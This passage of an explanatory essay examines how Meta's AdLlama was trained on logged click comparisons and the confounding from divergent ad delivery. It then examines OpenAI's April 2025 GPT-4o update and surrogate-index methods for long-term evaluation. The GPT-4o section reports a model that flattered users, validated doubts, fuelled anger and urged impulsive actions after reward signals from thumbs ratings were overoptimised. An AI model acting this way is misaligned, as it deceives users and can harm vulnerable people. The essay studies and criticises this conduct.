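That is not much better than guessing, but some of the recorded winners were probably wrong. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 impressions, the better one will have the higher recorded rate only about 71% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would score about 71% on such pairs. With 20,000 impressions each, the better text would win 96% of the time. The training loss gives both kinds of pair the same weight, so weighting pairs by how certain the winner is might have helped.

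Jiang and colleagues then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They added a length penalty to the usual KL penalty because the texts otherwise grew too long. Too many training steps still led to overoptimisation, and the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. They chose a stopping point using a small set of human comparisons and a second reward model trained on a different part of the data. The second model could be used to detect the first one's accidental errors, but not a bias that ran through the whole log, because it was trained on the same kind of pairs.

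### What the trial randomised

The trial ran for ten weeks from February 2024 and included 34,849 US advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad variations. It randomly assigned 17,217 advertisers to use AdLlama. The other 17,632 got a model trained to imitate sample texts written by contractors and a larger language model, but not trained on clicks.

| | Imitation model | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, adjusted | about 3.1% | about 3.3% |
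| Click-through rate, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% |
| Text variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |

AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% (p = 0.0296; 95% interval roughly 0.7% to 13%) after adjustment for advertisers' earlier click-through rates and other traits. Without adjustment, the rise was 13%. Advertisers with many impressions dominate the unadjusted average, so a chance difference between a few large accounts may explain much of the gap. Jiang and colleagues based the interval on variation between advertisers, the units they had randomised. Another formula they tried gave a standard error only a quarter as large.

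The experiment randomly assigned each advertiser a model, but advertisers chose which suggestions to keep, edit or ignore. The 6.7% is therefore the effect of *offering* AdLlama instead of the imitation model, which can differ from the effect of replacing one text with another. If changing the model affected the texts in only half of the impressions, for example, those texts would need to perform about 13% better to raise the average by 6.7%.

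Advertisers offered AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, although they made about the same number of ads. Meta tells developers that adding text options can improve an ad's performance, so some of the gain may come from having more texts. Suppose click-through rates vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points around 3%, and Facebook always shows the best text. Going from four texts to five would then add only about 0.04 points, or a little over 1%. Under these assumptions the extra texts explain a small part of the gain, but the trial doesn't measure their share.

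Comparing ads that used AdLlama's suggestions with ads that didn't would bring back the confounding that the trial removed, because advertisers who accept suggestions may differ from those who write everything themselves. Meta could instead have given both groups the same number of texts per ad, or randomised which suggestions ran.

Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, not sales, so their claim of a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment goes further than the evidence. They chose clicks because purchases are rare and therefore noisy, but an ad text can attract people who click and don't buy, just as hearts at Meta AI could rise while helpfulness fell.

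### Who saw which text

The main weakness of the logged pairs is that Facebook doesn't assign texts to users at random, so two texts with the same targeting settings can reach different people. Each time Facebook has space for an ad, it holds an auction whose result depends partly on how likely the user is to respond. According to MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization*, the feature behind the pairs shows whichever combination Facebook's system predicts will do best.

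Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, study the resulting differences in audience, known as *divergent delivery*. In a Facebook experiment, they ran recruitment ads for the City of Detroit with the same audience settings for every ad. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. Those ads had different pictures, but wording alone can have a similar effect. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, found that texts written by language models for a particular age group or sex could shift delivery towards that group by up to 8%, without any targeting instructions.

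Divergent delivery can make the better ad look worse. In an example from Braun and Schwartz, ad A has a larger effect than ad B on both of two kinds of user, whom they call Poets and Quants:

| | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Quants among viewers | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Ad B | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

Quants respond more to both ads, and Facebook shows ad B mostly to Quants, so B has the higher average. If 57% of each ad's viewers were Quants, A would average 23 and B 20. The ranking reverses like this only when the ads differ a little and the users differ a lot, which is likely with two versions of one ad text.

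If the two ads were in Jiang and colleagues' log, B's text would be the preferred answer and the reward model would learn to favour similar texts. Jiang and colleagues argue that, because everything else in the ad is identical, they can attribute the difference in clicks directly to the text. This is true only if the "effect of the text" includes its effect on who sees the ad.

The delivery system also influences which pairs enter the log. A text that starts badly may get few further impressions, never reach 2,000, and so be left out of the training data. The reward model is then trained on fewer texts that started badly, whether or not they would have done better with more impressions.

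### Meta's reply

Meta researchers and academic co-authors answered the criticism in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025). They examined 181,890 of the platform's A/B tests and compared the people who saw each version on 86 characteristics, most of which were components of the numerical profile that Meta uses to target ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

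Some of those differences are noise, because Burtch and colleagues included tests with as few as 30 sampled impressions per version. At that size, chance alone would push about 44% of differences past 0.2. The significance tests are more convincing because they allow for sample size, and 25% of them were significant at the 5% level, five times as many as random delivery would produce. That 25% is somewhat too high if the same people appear repeatedly in the sample, because Burtch and colleagues counted impressions rather than users.

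They regard divergent delivery as intentional, because it lets advertisers see how each version will perform under normal conditions. They also disagree with Braun and Schwartz about whether an advertiser can avoid it. When both versions had the same goal, audience and budget, 29% of differences still exceeded 0.2 in website traffic campaigns, but only 5% did in awareness campaigns. With stricter settings, including single images and about one impression per user, none of the differences exceeded 0.2 in three tests, and about 3% did in another 17 tests.

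The reply gives little reason for confidence in AdLlama's training pairs. Under the settings that work best, Facebook tries to reach many people without favouring those likely to click, whereas AdLlama was meant to help advertisers who want a response. A/B tests also first divide users at random, even if delivery then selects different people from each half. Users aren't divided this way between texts within one ad, so the texts' audiences could differ more than those in Burtch and colleagues' tests.

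### When the mixture is what the company wants

For an advertiser who plans to run the winning text on Facebook, the combined effect of wording and audience may be the right thing to measure, because a text that reaches frequent clickers brings the advertiser more clicks. Braun and Schwartz advise such advertisers to keep using the platform's tests, provided the conditions stay the same.

But the benefit might not last if every advertiser used the same model. Suppose half of Facebook's users click on 4% of the ads they see and the other half click on 2%, regardless of the text. An ordinary ad reaches both groups equally, so its click-through rate is 3.0%. If AdLlama's wording leads Facebook to show an ad to frequent clickers 60% of the time, its rate rises to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2%. That matches the trial's 6.7% gain, even though no user has become more likely to click.

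A trial that was small compared with Facebook as a whole would find this gain, because the extra frequent clickers would come mostly from advertisers outside the trial. If all advertisers used AdLlama, their ads could not all reach more than their share of frequent clickers, and the average would return to 3.0%. A gain from better wording would not disappear this way. Jiang and colleagues report clicks and impressions but not who saw the ads, so their results fit either explanation or both.

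The distinction also matters when a company uses a result elsewhere. Braun and Schwartz mention a large company that tests ideas online and applies the results to television, where no algorithm will find each ad the same viewers it had online. Jiang and colleagues suggest using their method for emails and product descriptions. It could work better there than on Facebook if the company randomly assigned texts to customers and trained a reward model on the results. A reward model trained on Facebook's clicks would be a poor substitute for that one.

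### What the trial shows about the logged comparisons

The trial is good evidence that the pairs contained useful information. If the recorded winners had been pure noise, training on them would probably not have raised clicks in a randomised test. But the control model had never learned from clicks, so the trial compared the complete training procedure with none of it. AdLlama differed from the control in its reward model, PPO training, length penalty and exposure to millions of real ads.

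The result therefore doesn't show that comparing texts within an ad was better than the alternatives. To test that, Meta would need a third group of advertisers using a model trained in the same way on pointwise click-through rates. A fourth group, with a model trained on pairs that Facebook had shown to similar audiences, would reveal how much divergent delivery had harmed the training. Meta could also compare the audiences of the two existing groups, using the characteristics that Burtch and colleagues examined.

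A small experiment could check the pairs more directly. For some impressions, Facebook would choose the user without considering the text, then draw one of the ad's texts at random, so that each text reached the same mix of people apart from chance. Braun and Schwartz quote a platform insider who had heard that switching off divergent delivery in A/B tests would take two to three years of engineering. Randomising the text within a few ads may be a smaller job.

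The check would not need many impressions. With 100 ads, two texts per ad and 2,000 random impressions per text, the average difference between logged winners and losers would have a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. If the winners had led by 0.3 points in the log, Meta could easily tell whether most of that lead remained. It should choose ads with many logged impressions, since winners picked from small samples would lose some of their lead even if both texts had always reached the same people.

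## The GPT-4o update that passed its A/B tests

Chatbot companies face a choice between measures, like the one between clicks and sales in the AdLlama trial. They can count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings within days, but may need months to learn whether a model helped anyone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users had responded well to it in a randomised test. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

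### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI published two accounts of the update: a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the review, OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one update. The GPT‑4o update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing ones.

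The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, and the results were favourable. In such tests it compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the experts who try each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the pre-launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

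OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

### What OpenAI inferred about the cause

In its review, OpenAI gives an "early assessment" that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably added to the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

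This is arithmetically plausible. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each shift the scores by 0.12 towards the flattering answer. With either change alone, the candid answer stays ahead by 0.08, so testing each change separately would not have revealed a problem. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training pushes the model towards it.

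Neither account compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's teams reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But it also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Those included the March version that OpenAI had just restored, so the signal added in April can't be the whole explanation.

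In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings on single answers and then overoptimised against it. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as happens with thumbs ratings.

### Return visits and the launch decision

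Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They describe a handful of candidate updates, one of which, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user. By then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company.

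Lambert argues that the sycophancy was a mistake rather than an attempt to increase engagement, and reports that people who train model behaviour at leading companies are not thinking about retention. That could be true, and the release process could still have favoured engagement. If a company produces several versions and releases the one that brings the most people back, it selects for whatever makes people return, even if nobody trained for that.

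### A precise estimate of the wrong quantity

Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI randomised the test badly. But even with random assignment, measuring whether users like an answer doesn't establish whether they benefit from it.

Suppose assistant A is candid and assistant B flatters its users. In the first week, 70% of A's users and 80% of B's approve of the answers. Six months later, 51% of A's users and 46% of B's say the assistant has been useful. The company wants to know how the assistants compare after six months, when B is 5 points behind, but it measures approval in the first week, when B is 10 points ahead.

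As in the earlier trial with 200 users per assistant, the 95% interval for B's lead in approval would be about 17 points wide. Adding a large, well-adjusted log might narrow it to less than 1 point. The company would then be much more confident in B's lead, even though B is the worse assistant for its purpose. Comparing the log with the trial would not expose the mistake, because both record approval and they agree.

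Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model raised that share to 0.08%, another 80,000 people would be affected, but average approval would hardly change. Even a trial that measured those signs directly would need about 1.2 million users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

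### The surrogate index

The company could wait six months for the outcome it cares about, but it would have to delay every release. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose predicting the long-term result from short-term ones. Their method uses two datasets:

| | Assistant used | Short-term measures | Long-term outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Recorded | Recorded | Not yet known |
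| Log | Not needed | Recorded | Recorded |

The short-term measures *S* are called *surrogates*. From the log, the analyst learns how they predict the long-term outcome *Y* among people with recorded traits *X*:

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*, log]

This prediction is the *surrogate index*. The analyst calculates it for everyone in the trial and compares the averages:

long-term effect of B = E[μ(*S*, *X*) | B, trial] − E[μ(*S*, *X*) | A, trial]

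Besides random assignment, two conditions must hold:

- *Surrogacy*: among trial participants with the same surrogates and traits, the long-term outcome doesn't depend on which assistant they used. The assistant must therefore act only through the surrogates, and no unrecorded factor may affect both the surrogates and the outcome.
- *Comparability*: people with the same surrogates and traits have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the log and in the trial. The log must also include every combination of surrogates and traits found in the trial.

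In the example, suppose the log comes from earlier, candid assistants. Of the users who approved in the first week, 60% found the assistant useful six months later, compared with 30% of the rest. The index then predicts

- A: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51%
- B: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54%

The estimated long-term effect is +3 points. If both conditions held, the company would have its answer after a week.

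Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme with randomised trials in several places. They treated Riverside as the trial and hid its later outcomes. They used three other locations as the log, after removing the record of who had received training. Their estimate from six quarters of short-term data was close to the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate from the full nine years of outcomes. A conventional trial would need about 2.4 times as many people to get the same reduction. The test was favourable because early employment is a natural predictor of later employment, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a much less direct measure of whether a chatbot has helped.

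### How flattery breaks surrogacy

B's extra approval comes from flattery, and flattered users may act on bad advice. Suppose only 50% of the people who approved of B find it useful six months later, rather than the 60% in the log. B's true long-term rate is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46%, which is 5 points below A's. The index overestimates B's rate by 8 points and so wrongly ranks B above A.

Surrogacy fails because two people who were equally pleased in the first week have different prospects depending on which assistant they used. Comparability also fails, because the log's 60% no longer applies to everyone in the trial who approved. Athey and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two errors. Here, about 7.5 points come from the failure of surrogacy and about 0.5 from the failure of comparability.

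The index would also be deceptively precise. With 200 users per assistant, its standard error is 0.3 × 4.3 ≈ 1.3 points, compared with 5 points if usefulness were measured directly after six months. The index's 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 5.5, but the true value is −5. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn that intervals from indices learned from logs can be far too narrow, particularly when the surrogates explain little of the long-term outcome.

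The two datasets can't show whether the conditions hold, because neither contains both the assignment and the long-term outcome. An analyst can still calculate how large a violation would change the decision. Suppose comparability holds, but users with the same first-week approval could differ by up to *c* points in the long run depending on which assistant they used. The true effect then lies within about 0.99*c* of the estimated 3 points. A difference of just over 3 points could reverse the sign, and most people would find that hard to rule out for a flattering chatbot.

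More surrogates may help. Athey and colleagues compare an informative advertisement with clickbait. Clicks predict purchases in a log of mostly informative ads, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a second surrogate should reduce the prediction error.

The chatbot company could similarly record whether users solved the problem they came with. In the linear version of the method, the analyst multiplies the trial's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight, estimated from the log, and adds the results. Suppose approval has a weight of 0.1 and the share of solved problems has a weight of 0.4. If B raises approval by 10 points but lowers the share of solved problems by 15, the estimated effect on long-term usefulness is 0.1 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = −5 points, which is correct. The estimate would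 be wrong again if flattery also did harm that neither measure picked up, such as gradually making people dependent on the assistant.

An index can also stop working once people start optimising for it, as P[Love] did when Meta trained on heart reactions. Participants in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper gave the example of a team that learns engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60, and so sends everyone a notification every seventh day.

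### Persistent confounding

Surrogacy can fail even without flattery. Suppose half of the users in the log are enthusiastic about AI. Of these, 90% approve in the first week and 70% find the assistant useful in the long run. For the other half, the figures are 50% and 30%. Within each group, first-week approval makes no difference to the long-term outcome.

In the pooled log, however, 56% of those who approved find the assistant useful later, compared with 37% of those who did not. An index based on these figures would predict a long-term gain of 1.9 points from a 10-point rise in approval, when the true gain is zero. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of confounding makes long-term effects look larger than they are. In the worst case, a change that increases short-term engagement reduces long-term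 retention, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

In *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination*, Imbens, Kallus and colleagues (2022) deal with a hidden trait that influences which option people choose, their short-term outcomes and their long-term outcome. Unlike the log Athey and colleagues use, theirs must record which option each person chose. They divide the short-term outcomes into three successive groups, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃, and use the first and last as separate clues to the hidden trait.

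Suppose users rate an assistant's usefulness in week one, in week six and after a year, and enthusiasts tend to choose B:

1. In the log, B's users rate it 1.5 points higher than A's users rate A in week six, and 1 point higher after a year.
2. In the trial, B's lead in week six is only 0.5 points. The other 1 point in the log must come from who chose B.
3. Among the log's users of the same assistant, each extra point in week one predicts 0.5 points in week six and 1 point after a year. Enthusiasm therefore affects the one-year rating twice as much as the week-six rating.
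4. The 1-point difference due to enthusiasm in week six becomes 2 points after a year. B's real long-term effect is 1 − 2 = −1 point.

Simply regressing the one-year rating on the week-six rating would underestimate the role of enthusiasm, because a single rating is a noisy measure of it. If half of the variation in week-six ratings among users of the same assistant is noise, the estimated ratio is 1 instead of 2, and B's effect appears to be zero. The week-one rating solves this because its noise is unrelated to the noise in week six.

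The general method replaces the ratio with a *bridge function*, *h*. The analyst finds an *h* that satisfies

E[*Y* | *S*₂, *S*₁, *A*, *X*, log] = E[*h*(*S*₃, *S*₂, *A*, *X*) | *S*₂, *S*₁, *A*, *X*, log]

where *A* is the option chosen, and then compares the average of *h* between the two arms of the trial. The early outcomes may affect the later ones only through the middle group, *S*₂. If a good first week formed a habit that the middle measures missed, the method would fail. The first and last groups must also carry enough information about the hidden trait, and that trait must be distributed alike in the log and the trial.

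Imbens and colleagues also tested this on GAIN, using San Diego's data as the trial and Riverside's as the log. They sampled people from Riverside so that training was linked to education, then deleted education from the data. The outcome was employment in the 20th quarter. The doubly robust version of their method, stabilised by a penalty on large coefficients, reduced the error of the raw log comparison by 68% to 95%. An earlier method that doesn't allow for persistent confounding reduced it by 3% to 40%. Without the penalty, the new method was erratic, and in one setting its average error was more than four times that of the raw comparison.

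Only part of the improvement came from handling the hidden trait. The raw comparison was already wrong by 5.3 percentage points before the researchers introduced any confounding, probably because the programme's effect differed between the two counties.

This method could account for flattery, because *h* may depend on the assistant as well as on the ratings. But it needs long-term outcomes from people who have already used the assistant, so it could not have assessed the GPT-4o update before release. It might help a company decide whether to keep a model that has been available for a year.

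### What long experiments have found

Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports more mixed results for launch decisions at Netflix. It compared two-week predictions with two-month results. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a clearly positive two-month result. These made up 65% of all the changes with a clearly positive two-month result.

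The workshop's exceptions include changes to content quality, the category most like flattery. Facebook once removed several quality rules, including rules against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube found the reverse when it demoted videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

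A chatbot update also keeps affecting users after the trial ends. Even if the first week's ratings captured everything the model did that week, they could not measure the effect of another six months of flattery. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change violates the classical surrogacy condition for this reason, and conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

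A company could run such an experiment without delaying a release by launching the update but leaving a random group of users on the old version for six months. In the example, an experiment with 5,000 users per assistant would estimate the difference in long-term usefulness with a standard error of 1 point. The result would arrive too late to inform that launch, but it would show whether the company's surrogates had predicted the difference correctly. The main practical difficulty is that other updates during those months would change what the experiment was comparing.

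### Choosing the long-term outcome

After the episode, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) adds that the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving its long-term measures of usefulness, but doesn't describe those measures.

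OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy in live tests. In early A/B tests, it found that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. In October 2025 it added evaluations for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Both measure a known harm directly instead of inferring it from users' approval.

The August post also says that OpenAI still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Retention is a risky choice of long-term outcome. HH's users came back more often during the A/B test, so a surrogate index for retention would probably have supported launching HH, and its prediction of higher retention might have been right. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day, and some protested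 at losing it.

People may return because a chatbot helps them or because they have come to depend on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use a chatbot more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it is a reason not to treat use as a measure of benefit. Even so, an internal OpenAI memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).
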